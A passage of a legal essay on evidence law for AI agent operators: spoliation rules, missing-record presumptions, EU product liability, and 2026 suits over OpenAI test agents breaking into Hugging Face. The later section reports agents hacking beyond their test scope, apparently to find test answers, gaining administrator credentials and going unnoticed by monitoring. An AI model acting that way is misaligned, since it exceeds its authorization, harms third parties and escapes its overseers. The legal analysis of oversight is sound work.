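Suppose a lawyer for the underpaid customers writes to the retailer on day 20, but nobody changes the deletion setting. A week later, the traces that existed when the letter arrived are gone. The rule does not require perfection, and judges consider a party's resources and its experience with lawsuits, but a retailer that could have changed one setting has little excuse. Relying on a vendor may not help either. Courts have sanctioned a party that lost data because it stopped paying a storage company, which then deleted the files. An operator that cancels its agent subscription during a dispute could make the same mistake. Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, notes that courts do not appear to have decided yet which steps are reasonable for AI data.

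Other records may replace part of what the retailer lost. Its order and payment records still show how much it owed and paid each customer, but not which instruction caused the short refunds or whether anyone saw an alert.

The judge then considers whether the loss prejudiced the customers, meaning it hurt their case. The rule doesn't say which side has to prove this. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI In Anticipation Of Litigation* (2026) suggests that courts may find prejudice more readily for AI data, because this data can reveal decisions that final documents don't. A judge who finds prejudice may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure it. For example, the judge could let the customers tell the jury about the lost traces, or bar the retailer from claiming that its monitor never raised an alert.

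The most severe measures are an adverse inference (by the judge, or by jurors on the judge's instruction), dismissal of the case and default judgment. They require proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, but the customers wouldn't also have to prove prejudice. Before 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed an adverse inference for mere negligence. Logikcull's *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery* quotes the rule-makers, who ended this because careless loss does not logically suggest the evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it. A careless company is as likely to lose a trace that would have cleared it as one that would have hurt its case.

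Intent can be hard to prove. In a Maryland case described in FBT Gibbons' *Unintentional Consequences*, a company's litigation hold left out five employees, and their data was gone nine months later. The court found that the company had failed to take reasonable steps but refused an adverse inference, because a poor hold is not the same as an intent to deprive the other side of evidence. The outcome was much harsher in a trade-secrets dispute between two self-driving startups, described in Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020). One of them, AllRide, left a 90-day email deletion setting running during the lawsuit and moved its staff to an app that could erase messages. The judge imposed terminating sanctions, which decide the case against the party that lost the evidence.

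The retailer that forgot its deletion setting is more like the Maryland company than AllRide. It would look more like AllRide if an engineer had shortened the setting from seven days to one the morning after the lawyer's letter.

Rule 37(e) covers only electronic data. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a driver's suit because he failed to preserve the crashed car for GM to inspect, even though he may only have been careless. Under the current Rule 37(e), carelessly losing the car's data could not have led to dismissal. Almost all the evidence an agent leaves is electronic, so the more lenient rule usually applies to operators.

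### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the missing data turned out to exist, so Rule 37(e) did not apply. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He looked down and reached for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

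After a crash, a Tesla car normally compresses its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla searched its index for two identifiers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computer units from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

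The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom for a default judgment, or at least a ruling that Autopilot was defective. She refused both in *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found that Tesla had negligently, not willfully, failed to locate the data, and the plaintiffs had everything three months before trial. Under Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying discovery orders, she made Tesla pay the lawyers' and experts' fees that the search had caused.

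In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% at fault and ordered it to pay $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). The jury assigned the other 67% to McGee. The plaintiffs tried the case only on strict product liability, so the verdict doesn't establish a negligence duty to monitor or keep records.

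Nobody can say how much the data dispute influenced the jury. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses solely to discuss it. By Tesla's account, Bloom ruled that the evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla also quoted the plaintiffs' expert, Missy Cummings, who told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. In a webinar covered by Insurance Journal, two outside experts instead emphasized Autopilot's availability on unsuitable roads, its weak monitoring of drivers, and Tesla's marketing.

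Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages when a manufacturer followed industry standards and someone else was mostly to blame.

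An operator that stores every trace could still have Tesla's problem if it can't find the right one. In Tesla's case, the car kept its own copy of the data, but an agent running on a developer's servers may leave no second copy for the plaintiffs' experts to find.

### Records deleted before anyone expected a lawsuit

If the retailer deleted its traces before it had any reason to expect a claim, Rule 37(e) gives the customers no remedy. Exterro's *Sapia v. Home Box Office* summarizes a case in which the plaintiffs had deleted text messages. The judge refused an adverse inference because the defendant had not shown that they did so after their duty to preserve began. The judge added that the plaintiffs' difficulty in proving their case without the messages might be sanction enough. That reasoning applies only when plaintiffs delete evidence, because they have the burden of proof. When an operator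 deletes its records, it becomes harder for its customers to prove their case.

A deletion policy does not fully protect a company in court. In *Lewy v. Remington Arms* (1988), the gunmaker had discarded customers' complaints after three years. A federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether three years was reasonable for that kind of record, how many similar complaints the company had received, and whether it had adopted the policy in bad faith. Rule 37(e) has since limited the penalties for lost electronic data, but these facts can still help a court decide when a company should have expected a lawsuit.

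Trucking shows what a legal retention period adds. To prevent fatigue, federal rules generally limit truckers who carry freight to 11 hours of driving after 10 consecutive hours off duty. Most must record their hours electronically, and their employers must keep the logs and supporting documents for six months. The EU AI Act sets the same minimum for logs from high-risk systems. An inspector can order a driver without a current log off the road. Injured people usually have years to sue, but the trucking company can delete the log after six months, so their lawyers write to the company soon after a crash to stop it from doing so. A customer who doesn't know that an AI agent handled her refund wouldn't know to send such a letter.

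The trucking rules don't require a jury to presume that a driver with a missing log was tired, but the *Judicature* article on *Rule 37(e)* explains two ways a separate retention duty can still matter. If a company knew about the duty and usually obeyed it, a sudden gap may suggest that someone destroyed the record on purpose. If the duty exists to protect people like the plaintiff, a court may also decide that the company should have expected the plaintiff to sue. An operator's own retention policy could support the first argument.

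In *O'Berry v. Turner* (2016), a trucking company kept only one printed copy of a driver's log and tracking data and lost it. A federal judge in Georgia called the company's behavior irresponsible, inferred that it had intended to deprive the plaintiffs of the evidence, and allowed an adverse inference. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the rule-makers' view, also quoted by Logikcull, that even reckless loss is not enough for an adverse inference. It suggests that some judges will interpret intent broadly when a company loses a record that everyone in its industry knows to keep.

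### Hospital records and the Valcin presumption

Rule 37(e) covers lost data, so it doesn't apply to records a company never made. The best-known American decision on how to handle such missing records is the Florida Supreme Court's *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Valcin* (1987).

Gregoria Valcin had a sterilization operation at a Miami hospital. A year and a half later, she nearly died from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Surgeons normally write a detailed report of an operation, but the report of Valcin's was missing or inadequate. Without an adequate report, her expert could not say whether the surgeon had been careless, and the trial judge ruled for the hospital without a trial.

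A lower appeals court reversed that ruling and created two presumptions. If the record was missing by accident, the court would presume that the surgeon had been negligent, but the hospital could rebut the presumption. If someone had deliberately failed to make or keep the record, the presumption would be conclusive and Valcin would win on liability. The Florida Supreme Court struck down the conclusive presumption because it gave the hospital no chance to rebut it.

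The court kept a rebuttable presumption. The patient must first show that the lack of an essential record prevents her from proving her case. If the record is missing or inadequate because of the hospital's negligence, the hospital then has to prove that the surgeon was not negligent. The presumption covers inadequate records as well as missing ones, so it is more useful than Rule 37(e) to someone harmed by an agent that logged very little.

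Florida courts have applied the idea outside medicine. In *Martino v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2005), a shopper said a cart had collapsed and injured her, but the store had kept neither the cart nor any video. The Florida Supreme Court refused to let her bring a separate claim for the lost evidence, partly because the *Valcin* presumption was available in her negligence case.

### Section 630h and the measure nobody recorded

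German courts presume less. Under section 630h(3) of the Civil Code, a court presumes that a doctor did not take a medically necessary and essential measure if the doctor did not record it or did not keep the patient's file. Doctors must keep files for ten years after treatment ends. Parliament enacted the section in 2013, and it largely confirmed what courts already did, according to Kern (2014) in *Obrácení důkazního břemene při odpovědnosti za újmu způsobenou chybou při ošetření*.

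The doctor can rebut the presumption, for instance with a nurse's testimony, though few people remember a routine check years later. Altmeyers' *Patient rights act* adds that the presumption does not automatically extend to causation. If a patient's file contains no blood pressure reading, the court presumes that nobody took one, but the patient must still prove that a reading would have prevented her stroke.

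Section 630h(5) goes further and has the court presume causation too if three conditions are met: a doctor failed to carry out a necessary test, the test would probably have shown something that required action, and ignoring that result would have been a gross error. An operator that never looked for a fault that any monitor would have revealed is in a similar position to that doctor.

In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an electronic patient file does not by itself indicate that a recorded medical measure took place if the software allows later changes without showing them. Courts might be similarly reluctant to trust an AI agent's traces if the operator's staff can edit them undetected.

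In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had never tested the noise on its ships, although it had a duty to do so. The English Court of Appeal held that an employer whose breach of duty leaves a worker without evidence risks adverse findings, and that judges should treat the worker's evidence generously. This is milder than reversing the burden of proof, because the judge still weighs the evidence.

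### Disclosure and presumed defects under EU law

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, penalizes refusing to hand over evidence. Under Article 9, an injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would have helped the plaintiffs in another Tesla crash case. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that a Florida judge sanctioned the company for producing test documents in a nearly useless format.

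If the defendant fails to disclose evidence, Article 10 of the directive requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent, but the defendant can rebut the presumption. The court must also presume a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's introduction gives the example of a product that cannot log its own operation although the law requires it to. The AI Act will require logging for high-risk AI systems from December 2027 at the earliest. A product that never logged its operation could therefore be presumed defective.

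When technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, a court can also presume either one if the plaintiff shows that it is likely.

These rules mainly apply to developers, because the directive makes manufacturers liable, along with importers and some other suppliers. A clinic that only uses an agent it bought is none of these. But an operator can become a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, puts its brand on someone else's, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service. Even then, the retailer's customers could not claim under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

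In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for operators, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts presume that an operator of a high-risk system had breached its duty of care if the operator refused to obey an order to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The evidential damage doctrine

The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein have proposed a more general solution. In *Liability for Uncertainty* (1997) and later work, they argue that a defendant who wrongfully deprives someone of the evidence needed to prove a claim has caused a separate harm, which they call evidential damage. A court could respond by shifting the burden of proof to the defendant or by awarding compensation for the lost evidence itself.

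The choice between these remedies matters. Suppose 100 people each lose $1,000. An operator's agent caused half of the losses and the victims' own mistakes caused the rest, but without traces nobody can tell which losses the agent caused. Each victim who blames the agent has a 50% chance of being right, which falls just short of the "more likely than not" standard.

| Rule | Each person receives | Operator pays in total |
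|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | $0 | $0 |
| Burden shifted to the operator | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Compensation for the lost evidence | $500 | $50,000 |

The operator caused $50,000 of harm, so only the last rule makes it pay the right total. But under that rule each person gets $500, whether they deserve $1,000 or nothing. Shifting the burden of proof compensates every real victim but makes the operator pay for losses it didn't cause.

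The doctrine addresses a weakness in ordinary negligence claims over missing logs. Failing to keep a log seldom causes the original loss, so a plaintiff can prove that the operator should have kept one and still lose on causation. Porat and Stein treat the loss of proof as a separate loss, which the failure does cause.

Israeli courts have used versions of the doctrine, particularly for missing medical records. American courts have been wary of compensating people for lost evidence. In *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998), the California Supreme Court refused to create a separate claim against an opponent who intentionally destroys evidence, because it worried about endless litigation and about juries having to guess what the evidence would have shown. The version of the doctrine that reverses the burden of proof has a better chance in the United States, because courts already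 do this in special situations, as with the motel pool that had no lifeguard.

### What a court could extend to agent operators

If a hospital in Florida or Germany lets an agent adjust patients' medication and the treatment record is missing, the existing rules on missing records already apply, because they cover the patient's care regardless of who or what made the decision.

Outside medicine, the biggest obstacle for plaintiffs is that few operators have a duty to make the record. In 2006 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden of proof against a bank that had not documented its investment advice, because the bank had no duty to write it down. The AI Act will give German courts a better basis for such a reversal against operators of high-risk systems, but not against a retailer that uses an AI agent for refunds. In the United States, a court might find that a contract,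 a promise to customers or a sector's rules created a duty to keep logs. It could also hold that reasonable care requires logging, though for now a plaintiff would need expert evidence to establish that.

*Valcin* seems the most promising American precedent, particularly where an operator's log was poor and no other source can fill the gap. But Florida's appeals courts do scrutinize such jury instructions. In January 2026, one reversed a $5.5 million verdict against Walgreens over improper jury instructions in a case about missing evidence, according to the law firm Maderal Byrne (2026). Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that a court ordered a new trial in another case because the jury was told it could infer a motorcyclist's negligence unless he proved otherwise.

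*Amended Rule 37(e)*, another *Judicature* article, explains that the federal rule on lost electronic data prevents judges from using state law to impose the rule's measures. An operator that carelessly lost its traces could therefore escape a *Valcin* presumption if it can move the case to federal court. Rule 37(e) doesn't mention records that never existed, so a federal judge might still apply the state presumption to an operator that logged nothing, leaving it worse off than one that logged everything and lost it. No court appears to have resolved this for AI agents.

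Plaintiffs can sometimes prove negligence without the record. Under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily wouldn't happen without negligence, if the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. The Florida Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *McDougald v. Perry* (1998), where a spare tire came loose from under a trailer and hit the car behind. The inference would be weaker for most agent failures, because agents make mistakes even when operators are careful, whereas a properly secured spare tire rarely comes loose.

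A German-style presumption about a single fact would suit agents better than a presumption of negligence. If a payment has no record of human approval, a court could presume that nobody approved it and leave the other issues to ordinary proof. An operator that obtained approval could easily rebut this by producing the entry, whereas proving it was careful in every respect might take a long trial.

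In US federal courts, if a business regularly records a certain kind of event, Federal Rule of Evidence 803(7) allows a party to use the absence of an entry to show that the event didn't happen. A retailer whose system normally logs every approval would have trouble explaining a payment with no logged approval. But because the rule requires regular records, it doesn't help the customers of an operator that never logged approvals.

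## The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. State attorneys general and advocacy groups have since demanded records from OpenAI and taken it to court, partly over how it monitored the agents. No trial has yet tested their claims about that monitoring.

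| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Legal basis | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 3 | Attorneys general of 15 states | Possible breaches of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws | OpenAI to keep its records and stop certain hacking tests |
| August | Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena | Records |
| September 29 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Unfair competition, based on a computer-crime law | Injunction |
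| September 30 | California's attorney general | Investigative subpoena | Records on model security and risks |
| November 12 | Four nonprofits | Unfair competition | Injunction against five AI companies |
| November 16 | California's attorney general | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Injunction, abatement, disgorgement and penalties |

### An attack its operator did not notice

OpenAI both developed and operated these agents. It had told them to hack as part of a test, but not to break into another company's servers, according to the public broadcaster KQED. OpenAI says the models reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, so the attack was over before OpenAI detected it.

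OpenAI had records of what the agents had done. On August 26 it published a technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent one. LASST's lawsuit draws on both, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST cites METR's findings that the agents did not try to notify any humans and that some of their reasoning treated the attack as "out of scope and unethical". A person or program that read this reasoning as the agents produced it might have raised the alarm, but weeks later it was mainly useful to plaintiffs.

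The attack was one of several incidents. By September 30, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations of "misaligned activity" by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Without the notices, some of those organizations might never have learned that an agent had affected them.

### The letter from 15 states

On August 3, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, asks OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and warns that losing them could lead to sanctions for spoliation. Several categories concern monitoring directly:

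- how OpenAI discovered the intrusion
- earlier cases in which its agents entered other computer systems without permission
- policies and oversight meant to keep tests safe
- concerns, complaints or recommendations about further safeguards, including more human monitoring
- the employees who were involved or knew about any of this

The complaints and recommendations could hurt OpenAI most. If an engineer asked for someone to watch these tests and a manager refused, a plaintiff would have evidence that OpenAI knew of both the danger and the precaution.

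The states took their account of OpenAI's monitoring from press reports. According to those reports, earlier tests had revealed disconnected monitoring systems, and testing produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. OpenAI could cite the volume of data to argue that nobody can read that much, while a plaintiff could argue that a company shouldn't run more tests than it can supervise.

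The letter's main legal effect is on the duty to preserve evidence, because after August 3 OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect a lawsuit. The letter is not a court order, so it does not compel OpenAI to hand anything over. The duty to preserve evidence probably began earlier, when OpenAI realized that its agents had broken into another company. The letter arrived about three weeks after the attack, so without an earlier hold, a log set to delete after seven days would already have been gone.

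The states also asked for more than the duty normally covers. Their request includes "all materials relating in any way" to any current or past test of advanced hacking, which could include tests with no connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI might reasonably try to narrow the request. The three suits over the intrusion are in California state court, where Rule 37(e) does not apply, but California law lets a judge or jury draw an unfavorable inference when a party willfully suppresses evidence.

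The letter also demands that OpenAI not punish staff for protected whistleblowing. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact with METR and another research group, Redwood Research, during reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information" and violated its policies. Plaintiffs will probably want to question them under oath, whether or not the law protected what they did.

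### Subpoenas before a lawsuit

Alabama's attorney general, who had signed the letter, subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to ThreatCluster's *Alabama AG Investigates OpenAI Over Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had not signed it, but he opened his own investigation and announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta said developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. The Federal Trade Commission has also confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

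An investigative subpoena lets an attorney general demand records before deciding whether to sue, which a private plaintiff normally can't do.

California says the subpoena gave it little advantage. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Much of the complaint therefore rests on "information and belief", as private plaintiffs' complaints often do.

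OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI did publish a technical report, notify other organizations and tell California how many incidents it had counted, but a regulator judging its monitoring would also want to see alerts, staffing schedules and internal messages.

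Companies often object to broad subpoenas and withhold privileged documents, and California sued only 47 days after serving this one. It isn't clear that any judge has considered whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

### LASST's computer-crime claim

LASST, a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29. It accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime statute, which forbids anyone to knowingly access a computer, or cause someone else to access it, without permission.

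Under the computer-crime statute, only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can bring a civil suit. LASST therefore uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that violate other laws. It must show that it lost money or property because of the violation, and it says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. That decision helps LASST, although OpenAI could reply that LASST informs the public about AI risks anyway.

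According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the alleged monitoring failure is that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and did not rein them in. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST alleges OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents began trying to get into Hugging Face's private data on July 10.

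Those dates matter because the statute requires knowledge. OpenAI can argue that it did not knowingly access Hugging Face's computers, since it learned of the attack only afterward. LASST relies on AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but that law does not establish what the defendant knew. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. The knowledge requirement would be easier to meet in a negligence claim, where it would be enough that OpenAI should have known.

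LASST is seeking attorneys' fees and an injunction against unauthorized access to other people's computers by OpenAI or its agents, but not damages. The injunction would not directly require monitoring, but it would give OpenAI a strong reason to act on warnings, because the company could be held in contempt of court if it knowingly let an agent break into a computer. LASST has not needed a subpoena for its first account of events because OpenAI's and METR's reports supplied much of it, but it would need internal records from discovery to prove what OpenAI knew between July 5 and July 10.

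OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a serious incident and said it had taken a series of actions in response, but it considers the suit "completely without merit".

### The suit against five companies

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of their lawyers. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI did not discover for days. It then lists incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, such as access to an Australian health database and a false report to Philadelphia police.

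The nonprofits allege that the companies do not understand their own systems and have no reliable way to control them, and conclude that the companies "must be stopped". On this view, closer monitoring of agents would not be enough.

California alleges instead that proper safeguards and oversight were available and that OpenAI left them out. This difference affects what a court could order, because a judge can require more monitoring if monitoring works, but would have to restrict the development or use of the models if nothing does. A court is likely to be much more reluctant to impose such restrictions. The nonprofits' position could help a defendant in an ordinary negligence case, because it implies that better monitoring would not have prevented the harm.

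Like LASST, the four nonprofits seek an injunction and would need discovery to obtain the companies' internal records. The incidents in the opening paragraphs of their complaint do not involve models from Google, Meta or SpaceX, so the plaintiffs may find it harder to connect those companies' conduct to a particular loss.

### California's case

California's suit focuses on monitoring more than the others do. In the announcement *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were misusing other organizations' resources.

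According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although "lost control" may be the state's wording. The figure doesn't show how serious each incident was, or how often tests went wrong, because the total number of tests isn't known. Some incidents were serious if California's allegations are true. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports allegations that agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own store of passwords and keys, and that others reached employee records in outside systems.

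The incidents OpenAI knew about before July would support the claim that the attack was foreseeable. Those it discovered only afterward are weaker evidence for that claim but stronger evidence of poor monitoring, because they had gone unnoticed in OpenAI's own tests.

The unfair-competition claim is partly about deception. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the further allegation that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety policy. A promise that goes beyond reasonable care may matter little in a negligence case, but a deception claim depends on whether the public statements were misleading, as in the FTC's charge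 against GoDaddy.

California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the maximum would be $44 million per defendant. Misleading statements could add more violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up money it gained through the alleged violations, a remedy called disgorgement.

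The other claim, public nuisance, covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. California courts decide what is unreasonable by weighing the gravity of the harm against the social value of the conduct, a test that somewhat resembles the Hand formula. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger, which here could include better monitoring. California courts have applied this old doctrine to modern products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Other states have been more cautious. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the lower court had extended nuisance law too far.

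Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI's practices may have been common. METR told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But common practice is not a complete defense, even in a negligence case, and a plaintiff could ask whether the other companies' agents carried on an attack for days without anyone noticing.

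A judge rather than a jury would probably decide California's case. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court held that parties have no right to a jury in unfair-competition suits for civil penalties. A judge would normally have to explain the decision, so the ruling could give more detail about monitoring than the Toyota verdict did. But it would not bind other courts unless an appeals court adopted its reasoning in a published opinion.

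### Negligence and damages

None of the three suits over the intrusion rests mainly on negligence. Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman comes closest, but the state filed it on June 1, before the attack, over the dangers of ChatGPT. It includes claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On September 28, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. That request could bring the company's testing practices into the case.

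Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Six of them had signed the August letter, but their complaints largely resemble earlier claims against Meta over harm to young users (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Private plaintiffs filed five suits the same week, including one over the collection of children's data. As of early December, nobody appears to have sued OpenAI for damages over the Hugging Face intrusion.

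Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff. Whitmer told WIRED that LASST acted because Hugging Face had not, which he attributed to unspecified "structural reasons". Hugging Face still has time to sue, because the computer-crime statute allows three years from the act or the discovery of the damage, whichever is later. As the owner of the affected computers, it could claim compensation, including the reasonable cost of checking what the agents had altered.

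If Hugging Face sued for negligence, causation would depend on what OpenAI should have noticed. OpenAI's own report says the agents went from running code in one place to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. A daily review could have come too late to prevent that, though it might have prevented some of the later damage. The alleged events of July 5 to July 7 would support a stronger argument. If OpenAI already knew that its agents had compromised an internal system, it could have kept the tests switched off until it understood what had happened. That would have delayed the tests but prevented the whole attack. OpenAI could answer that it reasonably believed it had fixed the problem, so its messages from those days would be important evidence of what it believed.

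### What the cases could mean for other operators

OpenAI is an unusual defendant because it was running its own experimental models, without some of the safeguards it uses in public products, on tasks designed to bring out their hacking abilities. Even if a court decided that OpenAI should have watched these tests around the clock, an ordinary operator such as the haulage firm could argue that its agent's work is nothing like those tests.

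Discovery in these cases could still help people who sue ordinary operators. It may reveal which monitors OpenAI had, what they cost, how often they missed something and which warnings its staff thought worth acting on. Plaintiffs elsewhere have had to guess at most of this. Protective orders may keep the details private, but a public trial or an injunction with written reasons would give other plaintiffs' experts something specific to cite. An operator that bought its agent from OpenAI might also be able to use the evidence to recover from OpenAI what it had to pay an injured customer.

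## How the fear of lawsuits can discourage monitoring and record-keeping

LASST based much of its case against OpenAI on a technical report that OpenAI had published. Other operators could conclude that they should watch their agents more closely or write less down. Writing less down can be rational, because an operator's records can prove that it knew about a fault and let the agent keep working.

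### How a record can hurt the company that made it

A log of a known fault gives a plaintiff proof of notice, meaning that the operator knew about the danger, so the plaintiff doesn't need to argue about what the operator should have known. Notice can also support punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff. Carelessness alone doesn't justify them. In California the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the misconduct or approved it. An alert is therefore more likely to support punitive damages if it was in a report to a vice president than if only a night-shift technician saw it.

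In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), Ford's own crash tests helped support an award of punitive damages against it. The tests had shown that a rear collision at about 21 mph could puncture the Pinto's fuel tank. After a Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, relying on evidence that managers knew the test results and put off inexpensive repairs. The plaintiffs would have had a weaker case if Ford had never run the tests, even though acting on the results might have prevented the fire.

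Courts rarely award punitive damages for breach of contract, so a retailer has less reason to fear them than a hospital whose agent schedules surgery. But even ordinary compensation can give a retailer a reason not to look for its agent's mistakes. Suppose the fault in the refund agent sends money to the wrong people. The retailer still owes its customers their refunds, however careful it was, but in practice it pays only those who notice the mistake and can prove it. In the table, customers recover 10% of their losses if the retailer has no traces and 60% if traces identify every wrong payment.

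| | Customers' expected loss | Retailer repays | Cost of monitor | Retailer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor or traces | $120,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Monitor and traces | $40,200 | $24,120 | $60,000 | $84,120 |

The monitor cuts the customers' expected loss by two-thirds, yet it doubles what the retailer repays them. The recovery rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever victims depend on the operator's records to learn that they lost anything. If the agent underpays customers and the retailer keeps the difference, the retailer has an even stronger incentive to ignore the fault.

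### What lawyers tell investigators after a cyberattack

The best evidence that companies act on this fear comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. The 23 lawyers included people from 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers.

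After a breach, a company usually hires outside investigators to find out how the attackers got in. About half of the 23 lawyers normally told the investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

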